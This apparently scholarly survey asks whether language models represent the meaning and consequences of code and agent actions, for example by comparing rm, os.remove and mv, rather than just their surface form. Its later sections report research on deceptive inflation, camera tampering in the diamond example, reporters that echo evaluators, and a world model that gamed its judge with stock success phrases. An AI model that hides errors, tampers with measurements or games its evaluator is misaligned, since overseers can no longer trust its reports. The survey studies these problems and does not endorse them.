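Full abstraction requires equivalent expressions to have the same denotation. Emulation only requires that δ can compute, from the two representations, whether the expressions are equivalent in a given context, so μ may keep any amount of irrelevant detail. If the language is known in advance, μ can return the source text unchanged and δ can contain an interpreter. This satisfies the definition for that language, even though a copy of the text represents only how the code is written. The requirement that the same δ work for a whole class of languages keeps the definition from being trivial.

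The standard forms for transparent languages meet the stricter requirement, because two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. But like Milner's model of PCF, they don't independently describe what the expressions mean.

For most programming languages, no network can meet the stricter requirement of giving two programs the same representation exactly when they are equivalent. If one did, we could decide equivalence by comparing representations, and Loader proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence even for finitary PCF. Any network that reads arbitrary programs must therefore give some inequivalent programs the same representation or some equivalent programs different ones. We can still ask whether it gets the equivalences right for programs that people write.

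The theorems provide little evidence about that. The possibility proof relies on a search in which the learner chooses its own questions, whereas a language model learns from text its developers collect, by small adjustments to its weights. In the impossibility proof, a learner fails if it is wrong about a single enormous number. Real text also contains more than assertions, since a manual might, for example, give the value of `M` or explain in English what `+` does.

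### Training a model on equations

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on small models of the time in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). They then trained models on 819 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). Neither T nor F stood alone on one side of an equation, so the data never directly gave the value of a formula.

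A model built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, learned the language well. Using its activations, a probe correctly classified whether two new formulas had the same value 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a network with random weights. A model built like RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens, could also evaluate formulas, but the probe didn't detect this and scored only 50.1%. When Wu and colleagues checked which truth value the model assigned the higher probability for a formula, it was the correct one 95% of the time.

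The probe succeeded only when the model's training data included equations that carry no information about logic. Without statements of the form a = a, the probe's accuracy on the GPT-2-style model was at chance. Adding them raised accuracy to 92.7%, and also adding the reverse of each equation (b = a for a = b) raised it to 98.8%. These extra equations helped the model learn what the equals sign means. Bender and Koller were right that a learner must be able to interpret assertions, but this model learned to do so from its data.

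Wu and colleagues then made the language non-transparent by giving "not" a side effect. When "not T" occurs next to another part of a formula, every T in that part means F. For example, ((¬T) ∨ T) is normally true, but here the T on the right means F, so the formula is false. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9% for the GPT-2-style model, while the RoBERTa-style model's accuracy fell to chance on both kinds of test. Context-dependence made the meanings harder to learn, consistent with the theory, but didn't make learning impossible.

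Tests in English found a similar weakness. If a woman doesn't know that Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, or the reverse. Frege found that in such contexts the sense of an expression matters as well as its reference. Probes on GPT-2 and BERT could not distinguish these contexts from ordinary ones in sentences that contained both, but these models are far weaker than current ones.

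### A robot in a grid

Formulas have values but no intermediate states. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) asked whether a model would learn a program's intermediate states if its training text showed only the first and last states. Their programs control a robot in an 8-by-8 grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. The programs have no loops or conditions.

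Each of the 500,000 training examples consisted of five pairs of grids, each showing the world "before" and "after", followed by a program that turned every "before" into its "after". The model, with 350 million weights, learned to predict this text one token at a time. Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations after every command and trained probes to read three facts about the robot: its position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle blocked it. None of these intermediate states appeared in the training text. Combined accuracy reached 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the most powerful probe. Over the second half of training, this accuracy rose in step with the share of programs the model wrote correctly.

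But the activations might contain only a record of the grids and commands, in which case the probe could have learned to run the program itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean and reran the same programs under the new rules. They then trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the model's original activations. If the activations held only a record of the text, the new rules should be about as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

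| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right turns exchanged | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| Every command changed | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the changed rules, and worst when every command had a new meaning. The activations therefore fit the robot's real rules better than the changed ones. However, the most powerful probe still scored 76% with rules that the model had never encountered, so a high score alone would have been poor evidence. The evidence is the drop in score, which is only 6 points for that probe and 10 to 12 for the others. Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to see whether the model used this information when choosing its next command.

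The model also sees far more than code, because the before-and-after grids show what each program does to five different worlds. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that next-token training can teach only form, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about a learner that sees no inputs or outputs.

### Putting the execution into the text

Developers have since started training models on the steps of a program's execution. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a Code World Model with 32 billion weights. Part of its training data came from running more than 120 million Python functions and recording the local variables before and after each line. If x is 3 and the next line is `y = x + x`, the text that follows records that y is now 6. This is Plotkin's transition system in written form, where each line of code is one step.

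Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to such a model, because its training text includes the execution that their learner's text lacked. The model scored 94.3% on CruxEval-Output, which tests how well a model predicts what short Python functions return.

These traces still limit what the model can learn about an action, because they leave out global variables and effects outside the program. If a line deletes a file, for example, the recorded variables may be the same before and after it.

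A high score on ordinary Python also doesn't show whether a model applies the rules of the language at every step or recalls the results of similar code.

### Changing what the symbols mean

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. The benchmark gives models the formal rules of a small C-like language and a program written in it, then asks for the final values of the program's variables. In one version of the language, operators swap meanings, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replace the operators and keywords.

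Under the exchanged rules, the two doubling programs are no longer equivalent. When x is 1, `y := x + x` gives 0 and `y := 2 * x` gives 2. A model that relies on what the symbols usually mean would answer 2 for both.

The table shows the share of short, human-written programs for which models gave the right final values when the rules described execution in small steps.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
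|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

QwQ could follow unfamiliar rules, since it got 86% right with symbols it had rarely seen. It failed when a familiar symbol had a different meaning, which suggests that old associations overrode the rules. The notation also mattered, as QwQ scored 71% when the rules for the exchanged operators used coarser steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected on short programs, so the paper's title overstates its own results. On long, randomly generated programs, however, Gemini's accuracy fell from 69% to 39% when the operators exchanged meanings.

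The task is also hard because it requires tracking many values. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) simplified it in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* by asking only whether a program runs or breaks one of the rules, and which rule it breaks. Open models with up to 32 billion weights still did much worse under altered rules. This time, new symbols usually lowered performance more than exchanged ones. That is probably because only one of the five tested errors, division by zero, involves an operator whose meaning changes in the exchange, while two others depend on the keywords `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replace.

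These models are now old or small. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested newer ones in November on two invented languages. The first uses unfamiliar symbols, and the second also reverses every condition, so a `while` loop runs as long as its condition is false. The models had to predict the outputs of two programs on a given input and, in a separate task, prove that the two programs are equivalent.

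| Model | Both outputs right, new symbols | Both outputs right, conditions also reversed | Proof accepted at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 73% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 55% | 53% |

The best current models can therefore run short programs under rules that contradict the usual meanings of the symbols. The claim that language models depend on those meanings no longer holds for these models on tasks like these.

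The proofs test more than individual runs, because a proof has to cover every permitted input. They use a version of Hoare's triples that relates two programs. For the doubling programs, with subscripts marking which program a variable belongs to, the claim is

{x₁ = x₂} `y := x + x` ~ `y := 2 * x` {y₁ = y₂}

which means that if x starts out the same in both, y ends up the same. A model breaks long programs into pieces, states what must hold between them, and submits the argument to an automatic checker.

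Asking only for a verdict would have revealed much less, because every pair in the benchmark was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right every time. In one example, both Sol and Opus correctly judged that an optimised program for drawing fractals was equivalent to the original. But Opus justified this by claiming that x and y had the same values in both programs each time the main loop began. This was false in a run that Wang and colleagues worked through, where the values at that point were (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version. When Opus had to write a formal proof, it supplied a correct condition that covered this case.

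The acceptance rates also depend on formatting as well as reasoning. Opus's first proof was malformed on 58 of the 200 tasks, and with feedback from the checker its acceptance rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%. Models may also leave steps as assumptions for a solver to confirm. On 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna eventually produced an accepted proof, these assumptions covered about 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. An accepted proof establishes that the programs are equivalent, but the model may have worked out only a small part of why.

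### The same computation in different words

A model might follow a programming language's rules by writing out each step, without its activations representing what the program does. Researchers test for such representations by comparing activations for programs that are written differently but compute the same thing.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compared implementations of one algorithm in several programming languages and concluded that the middle layers of two models are largely unaffected by the differences in form. Because any two pieces of code may have similar activations, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average similarity of randomly paired programs. Even then, two solutions to one problem may have similar activations because they share constants or variable names. A harder test would include programs that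 look alike but do different things, such as `y := x + x` and `y := x * x`, which differ by one symbol but give the same result only when x is 0 or 2.

In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo studied how Llama 2 represents a variable's type, such as whole number or text. A probe trained on the model's activations for Python code also identified types perfectly in Java and Go. When North and colleagues disabled the attention heads that carry type information in all three languages, the probe's accuracy fell to 65% on Java and 35% on Go. The model therefore uses shared components to represent types across languages. But you can tell little about what a program computes from a variable's type, and these programs declared their types in the text.

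Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whole functions by changing activations. Their hypothesis is that a model's state Z, when it is about to write a program, is approximately a sum of separate parts:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Z₀ is common to all tasks, and strategy means the choice between a loop and recursion, where a function calls itself. If this is right, the difference between "add up the digits" and "multiply the digits" should be about the same in every language. The test works like this:

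1. Give the model a request, such as adding up digits in Java, followed by a closing text that is the same for every task.
2. Block its access to the request, so it has to rely on its activations at the closing text.
3. In other languages, measure the average difference between the activations for multiplying and for adding.
4. Add this difference to the activations for the Java request and let the model write a program.
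5. Check that the program is in Java and passes six tests for multiplying digits.

This worked most of the time in three strong open models that are transformers or close relatives, and in RWKV-7, a recurrent network. Christensen and colleagues could also add the function and the language separately to a prompt that mentioned neither. The same edits failed in Pythia, an older model with little training on code. Because changing the activations changed the program, these results are better evidence that the models use a shared representation of the function than similarity or a probe would be.

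The test used only four functions, chosen because the models could write them without looking back at the request. The requests also had the same wording across languages, so the shared part might represent the description "multiply the digits" more than the computation. Another experiment makes this less likely. Christensen and colleagues showed the models a program in one language, without a description, and transferred the resulting state to a prompt that asked for a different language. The models usually wrote a correct program, even for algorithms the researchers had invented, which have no common name.

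The state could also have held a copy of the example. When Gemma-4-31B could look back at a program in the same language, it copied it exactly in 39 of 40 trials. When it couldn't look back, it never produced an exact copy, but 31 of its 40 programs were correct. So Gemma's state preserved what the program did better than how it was written. RWKV-7, by contrast, reproduced the original text in 35 of 40 trials after the researchers transferred its state. A recurrent network keeps everything it has read in its state, so it can hold both the text and a reusable representation of the function.

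Even when the models didn't copy, they didn't fully separate function, language and strategy. When Christensen and colleagues steered Gemma toward using a loop in Java by adding a difference measured in Haskell, it wrote valid Java, but the program was closer in style to Haskell than the one it wrote when they asked for a loop directly.

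## What it means to represent an action's consequences rather than its form

An AI agent often acts by writing text that a computer then runs. To delete a file, it might write the shell command `rm report.txt` or the Python call `os.remove("report.txt")`, which look different but have the same result. The command `mv report.txt /tmp/` looks more like the `rm` command, but it moves the file to a folder for temporary files, where someone can still find it. A model that represented only the form of its actions might group the two shell commands together, while one that represented their consequences would group the two deletions.

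To make this exact, we can treat an action as a small program. Its denotation is then a state transformer, a function from the state before the action to the state after it. The state s now records the files on a computer instead of the values of variables:

⟦`rm report.txt`⟧(s) = s with `report.txt` removed from the current folder

⟦`mv report.txt /tmp/`⟧(s) = s with `report.txt` in `/tmp/` instead of the current folder

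If chance plays a part, ⟦a⟧(s) is a probability distribution over the states that may follow.

The text that an action prints may not reveal its consequences. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of deleting `report.txt`. The deletion may print nothing informative, but a later `cat report.txt`, which normally displays the file, has to fail. They therefore describe an environment as returning both a new state and an observation for each action. Their simulator keeps its own record of the current state, because rereading earlier output might not reveal that the file is gone.

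### Three readings of one deletion

Each kind of semantics describes the three actions differently.

| | `rm report.txt` | Python's `os.remove` | `mv report.txt /tmp/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system call on Linux | `unlinkat` | `unlink` | a form of `rename` |
| Change of state | file gone | file gone | file now in `/tmp/` |
| {`report.txt` is the only copy} action {a copy still exists} | false | false | true |

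The calls differ for all three actions, but they can mislead. If `/tmp/` is on a different disk, `mv` copies the file there and deletes the original, much as `rm` would. Someone watching only for deletion calls would record a deletion, although the contents survive. The two deletions are grouped together if we compare changes of state. They are also grouped together under the Hoare triple, but only because its precondition rules out a backup elsewhere. With a backup, a copy would still exist after any of the three actions.

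Planning researchers have long described actions in the axiomatic way. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) explains that in the STRIPS notation, an action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. `rm report.txt` requires the file to be in the folder and deletes that fact. `mv report.txt /tmp/` deletes the same fact and adds the fact that the file is in `/tmp/`. *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave a neural network descriptions of this kind, so that it chose between actions by their effects. Two actions with the same listed effects are already alike in such a network's input. A language model usually gets only the text of a command and has to infer the effects.

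### Equivalence for an observer, a set of states and a horizon

Whether two actions have the same consequences depends on who checks, where the actions start and how long the checking goes on. Let O(s) be what an observer sees in state s, let S be a set of starting states, and let the horizon k be the number of further actions that may follow. Actions a and b are equivalent, written a ≈ b, if

Pr(what O sees | s, a, c) = Pr(what O sees | s, b, c)

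for every s in S and every permitted sequence c of up to k follow-up actions. The observer looks once after the action itself and once after each follow-up. The follow-ups do the job that the surrounding program does when we compare fragments of code.

Take k = 0 and an ordinary folder containing `report.txt`.

| Observer | `rm` and the Python call | `rm` and `mv` |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the current folder | equivalent | equivalent |
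| Searches the disk for the file | equivalent | different |
| Reads the command log | different | different |

For an observer who reads the log, an action's form is one of its consequences, because each action leaves different text there. A longer horizon can also make actions distinguishable. With one follow-up action (k = 1), an observer who only lists the folder can tell `rm` from `mv` if `mv /tmp/report.txt .` is available, since that command restores the file after `mv` and fails after `rm`.

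We also have to decide which follow-ups to permit, since restricting them can merge actions, just as it merged histories in Baltieri and colleagues' example of a hidden bit. If we permit only the follow-ups an agent would actually take, an agent that never looks in `/tmp/` could treat `rm` and `mv` alike, but it couldn't then use its model to decide whether to start looking there.

Now let R be some part of a model's internal state, and let R(a) be its value once the model has read or written the action a. R represents consequences, relative to O, S and k, if

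R(a) = R(b) exactly when a ≈ b

This is full abstraction applied to actions. If the observer searches the disk, R merges too much when it has the same value for `rm` and `mv`, and splits too much when it has different values for the two deletions. The condition applies only to part of the model's state, because the model may need the rest to remember which command it ran. Activations are almost never exactly equal, so in practice two values count as the same if exchanging them makes no noticeable difference to what the model does next.

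An arbitrary code number for each class of actions would meet this condition without indicating what any action does. A stricter condition comes from Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*. They treat actions as partial functions on the states of the world, since an action may be impossible in some states, and count two actions as equivalent if they lead to the same state from every starting state. Write a∗w for the state that follows when an agent does a in state w, and let f turn world states into the agent's internal states. For each action a, the agent should have an internal operation a′ such that

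f(a∗w) = a′∗f(w)

When an agent represents an action's consequences, taking the action and then representing the new state gives the same result as representing the current state and then applying the internal operation for that action. The agent can therefore work out where a sequence of actions leads without trying it. Causal abstraction requires a similar condition to hold for interventions.

In Dean and colleagues' simplest example, an agent moves around a two-by-two grid, and if it leaves on one side it returns on the opposite side. Moving up leads to the same square as moving down, and moving left to the same square as moving right. The infinitely many sequences of moves therefore have only four distinct effects. Earlier work on this condition required every action to have an inverse. Eating an item or deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone, so Dean and colleagues extended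 the condition to irreversible actions.

### The same in this state, or in every state

The command `rm *` deletes every visible file in a folder. If `report.txt` is the only file there, `rm *` and `rm report.txt` have the same effect. But if someone first adds `notes.txt`, `rm *` deletes that too.

Two actions that are equivalent in one state may therefore have different consequences when other actions come first. It is safer to require equivalence in every state, because the two actions then remain equivalent whatever earlier actions have done.

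Actions are also rarely equivalent in every state, and even our two deletions are not. At a terminal, `rm` prompts for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file, while `os.remove` deletes it without prompting. How `mv` compares with `rm` also depends on the state. If the current folder is `/tmp/`, `mv` fails and the file stays where it was, so listing the folder is enough to tell `mv` from `rm`. If `/tmp/` already contains another `report.txt`, `mv` normally overwrites it, so it destroys a file too.

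An agent rarely knows the exact state of the computer, so a sensible choice for S is the set of states consistent with everything it has read so far. The agent can treat `rm *` and `rm report.txt` as the same action if it has just listed the folder and seen only `report.txt`, but it needs to distinguish them if it hasn't looked.

The agent's current view may also give it too little information, as *Tycho* (2026) notes of agents that learn to play unfamiliar games. The screen shows the same empty prompt after `rm` as after `mv`. If a user might later ask for the file back, the agent has to remember whether it deleted or moved the file, because the screen no longer shows this.

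### Bisimulation and homomorphisms

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a well-developed theory of when two situations are the same. It usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. This definition refers to itself, so we take the largest relation that satisfies it. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) traces the idea to Milner and David Park, who introduced it around 1980 for systems without probabilities.

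Bisimulation compares two states under the same action, so it can't match `rm` with a Python call. Matching them requires MDP homomorphisms, which simplify states and actions together. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, explains that a homomorphism may map the pairs (s, a) and (t, b) to the same simplified pair only if they earn the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each class of states. In Rosas's example of walking, "advance the free leg" is a command to the right leg when the left foot is on the ground and to the left leg when the right foot is, so different commands play the same role. If every action must keep its own label, a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation.

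When s and t are the same state, this comes close to our equivalence of actions, with the reward as the observer and no limit on the horizon. It can be stricter, though, because it compares the states an agent passes through as well as what an observer sees. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) describes bisimulation as the strongest of the many notions of equivalent behaviour researchers have considered for systems running in parallel.

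Merging actions in this way doesn't change the best achievable reward. *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2022) uses this fact to replace all actions with a single hypothetical one. In a grid, for example, we could treat any step into a square as a step up from the square below. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent then needs to learn only one value for each state instead of one for each action in each state.

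Exact equivalence is fragile. If one way of deleting a file always works and another fails once in a thousand attempts, they aren't equivalent, however little the difference matters. Researchers therefore often measure a distance between actions instead:

d((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ·W

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future, and W is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one action's distribution over next states into the other's. Suppose both deletions earn the same reward, "file gone" and "file still there" are 1 apart, and γ is 0.9. The distance between the deletions is then 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. If a failure wiped the whole disk, and we put that state 10,000 away from "file gone", the same one-in-a-thousand chance would give a distance of 9. So the distance can be tiny when a rare failure is harmless and still be large when it is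 a disaster.

### What a weak observer leaves out of training

Suppose developers reward a model only for how the current folder looks, and no follow-up during training ever brings back a file from `/tmp/`. For this observer, `rm` and `mv` are equivalent throughout training, so for every starting state s and every sequence of follow-ups c,

E[reward | s, `rm`, c] = E[reward | s, `mv`, c]

A model that distinguishes the two actions can't get more reward than one that treats them alike, so the reward doesn't push the model to either distinguish or merge them. The model may have learned the difference from manuals before this training, and may keep that knowledge. It may also have picked up a habit of using `rm` when `mv` would be safer, which this training would never correct.

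Developers sometimes want an agent's model of the world to leave things out. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes tailoring the model to its intended use. It calls two models equivalent if they lead to the same updates for a chosen set of policies (ways of acting) and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states. Such a model can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes. According to *Deciding What to Model* (2022), only the true model is equivalent to the environment when the sets include all policies and all value functions, and shrinking either set can only let more models qualify. If the chosen value functions depend only on the current folder, a model in which `mv` destroys files is equivalent to one in which it moves them to `/tmp/`. Ignoring the difference saves effort,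 but it becomes a problem when someone cares what is in `/tmp/`.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a human evaluator who sees only part of what happened forms beliefs about the rest and tends to prefer whatever seems better on average. Suppose the evaluator sees that `report.txt` has left the folder and thinks it equally likely that the agent deleted it or moved it. If deleting is worth D to the evaluator and moving is worth M, the feedback depends only on (D + M)/2. An evaluator with D = 0 and M = 10 gives the same feedback as one with D = 10 and M = 0, so no amount of feedback can show whether the evaluator wants the file to survive. The paper uses the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined, and proves that it can remain even when the training method models the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

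Ordinary training doesn't take the evaluator's beliefs into account, so it favours whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, it has at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. One is deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. For example, an agent might hide the error messages from a failed installation. The other is overjustification, where the agent gives up something of real value so that the evaluator doesn't underestimate it. They also tested a training method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three of them, and in the fourth the feedback was ambiguous.

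### Knowledge that the evaluator cannot check

A model may also fail to report a difference that it represents but its evaluator can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

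The developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using easy cases in which people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would answer these cases equally well. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. If people label some of the training cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. In our example, the evaluator might see the folder without `report.txt` after `mv` and conclude that the file no longer exists. A human simulator would give the same answer, while a direct translator would say that there is a copy in `/tmp/`.

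*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this worry as a theorem and proves it. The theorem covers training methods that don't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training. If the evaluator is never wrong during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will do this.

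The title is stronger than the theorem, which shows that honesty isn't guaranteed but not how likely it is. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, and such a method would need to find a part of the model that represents consequences.

But no method of questioning can extract information that a predictor doesn't contain. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a predictor forecasts a reassuring video because someone will tamper with the camera, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering. This is plausible when predicting the video requires working out the tampering. Predicting folder listings is easier. The rule that the file leaves the folder is enough to forecast the result of both `rm` and `mv`, so a predictor of listings may contain no information about the copy in `/tmp/`.

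Some researchers hope to make the problem easier. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that sensor tampering may be easier to detect than hidden facts in general, because failed attempts can leave evidence, though it calls this view quite speculative. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which standard applies, in the hope that the model will later meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. In our example, some training sessions might use a folder listing and others a search of the disk. This would encourage the model to distinguish `rm` from `mv`, but it would still have to generalise beyond the best evaluator available.

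### When the form matters, and other difficulties

Form can matter even when the result is the same. A company might let its agent run `rm` but forbid scripts, so that staff can review every command. An agent that deletes a file through Python breaks this rule, even though the disk ends up the same as it would with `rm`. If we include permissions and past commands in the state, the breach becomes a lasting fact about the world, and we can treat a broken promise the same way.

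Honesty is harder to treat this way. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent itself considers most likely. Two agents could give the same true answer, with the same effect on everyone who hears it, even though only one believes it. An observer would have to see their beliefs to tell them apart. We could add to the state whenever such a case comes up, but eventually no two actions would be equivalent. It seems better to accept that consequences aren't all that matters. The definition covers only what it takes to represent consequences, and a trustworthy agent also has to represent an action's form.

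The choice of horizon may also look arbitrary. Many computers clear `/tmp/` when they restart, so an observer can tell `mv` from `rm` by searching the disk straight after the action, but not by searching only after a restart. Our definition compares everything the observer sees along the way, so a longer horizon can separate more actions but never fewer. With no limit, even the extra electricity that Python uses might eventually make a visible difference somewhere.

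Rosas notes that if we look only one step ahead, two actions can seem similar despite having different long-term consequences. A distance measure from earlier research avoids this by applying itself again to the next states, so it covers the whole future but gives later differences less weight. Someone still has to choose the discount factor γ, which sets how quickly the weights shrink. With γ = 0.9, a difference 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full size. In a small, finite world, this choice isn't a problem because extending the horizon eventually reveals no new distinctions, and *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that a computer can find the bisimulation classes efficiently. Elsewhere, no horizon is right for every purpose, so anyone who says that a model represents consequences should specify both the horizon and the observer.

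A model may also represent an action's effects but ignore them when choosing what to do. Friedl and colleagues discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent could know that `rm` would destroy the only copy of a file and run it anyway. Baltieri and colleagues similarly note that an internal state may be enough to predict observations but not the agent's own actions. The definition still holds, because it concerns what a model represents and not what it aims for. But researchers need to test a model's predictions and its choices separately.

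### Crossing form with effect

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers vary the form and effect of actions independently. The four pairs below are for an observer who searches the disk. The command `cp` copies a file and leaves the original in place.

| | Same effect | Different effect |
|---|---|---|
| Similar form | `rm report.txt` and `rm ./report.txt` | `mv report.txt /tmp/` and `cp report.txt /tmp/` |
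| Different form | `rm report.txt` and the Python call | the Python call and `mv report.txt /tmp/` |

If part of the model represents consequences, its activations should be closer for commands that have the same effect, even if they look different. If it represents form, its activations should be closer for commands that look similar. The most informative test compares `rm` and the Python call, which have the same effect but look different, with `mv` and `cp`, which look similar but have different effects. The two hypotheses predict opposite results for which pair is closer.

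A model could do well on this by memorising what common commands usually do, so researchers should also change the effect while keeping the command the same. For example, if `report.txt` is a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, `rm report.txt` removes only the pointer and the file's contents survive. Researchers could also tell the model that `rm` moves files to a recycle bin on this computer, much as PLSemanticsBench swapped the meanings of `+` and `-`.

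Similar activations don't show that the model uses them, so the experiment also needs an intervention. Researchers could copy the part of the activations they think represents the consequences from a run on `rm report.txt` into a run on `mv report.txt /tmp/` (an interchange intervention), then ask the model two questions.

| What the copied part holds | "Does a copy still exist?" | "Which command ran?" |
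|---|---|---|
| the consequence | changes to no | stays `mv` |
| the form, from which the model later works out the consequence | changes to no | changes to `rm` |
| nothing that these answers depend on | stays yes | stays `mv` |

The researchers can't distinguish a representation of consequences from one of form by asking only about the file, so they have to ask about the command too. They should also copy the same part from a run on the Python call into a run on `rm`. If that part holds only the consequence, neither answer should change.

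Researchers could instead test the model's choices by asking it to restore the file. After a successful copy from `rm` to `mv`, a model that acts on what it represents should look for a backup or report that the file is gone. If it still runs `mv /tmp/report.txt .`, it may be using the copied part to answer questions but not to decide what to do.

A transformer can still use the text of the original command, which could undo the intervention. Researchers would have to block this access, as Christensen and colleagues did in their experiments on code, or change the activations at every position that carries the information. They would also need to limit the flexibility of their search for the right part of the model, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit. As a safeguard, they could choose the part using some commands and test it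 on others, such as a deletion in a programming language not used in the search.

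## Evidence on whether models track consequences

A model might predict what a command will do, hold that information in its activations, or use it when choosing an action, and each needs separate evidence. Studies of frontier models mostly test prediction. Studying internal states requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models.

### Predicting the response to a command

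A language world model simulates an agent's environment. Given the history of actions and responses and the agent's latest action, it predicts the text of the environment's next response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two such models, trained on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects, web search and phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the world model has to predict that the script will run out of memory.

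The team also built a benchmark from 2,170 steps that agents took in real environments. A judge model compares each prediction with the real response and marks it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Some content, such as the text of a file, has to match exactly, while a process ID only has to be plausible. The table shows average marks, rescaled from 0 to 100.

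| World model | Terminal | Software projects | Search | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 68.49 | 37.82 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 35.14 | 56.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without this training | 55.30 | 64.44 | 30.81 | 54.74 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is tiny, and a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of predictions were right. All three judge models the team compared gave the highest marks for format and consistency and the lowest for factual accuracy. The world models therefore reproduce the form of a response better than its content. During training, the model also learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its marks without making the simulation more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this partly by having code check some predictions.

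A model may also predict the next response correctly but miss a change that prints nothing, such as a deletion. Long and colleagues tested for this by letting an agent complete tasks in a simulated environment, then replaying its actions in the real one. In ALFWorld, a text game about moving household objects, the agent succeeded on 97% of tasks when an ordinary prompted model simulated the game. When they replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. In one run, the agent used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The simulator responded that the object had moved, and its later responses were consistent with that error.

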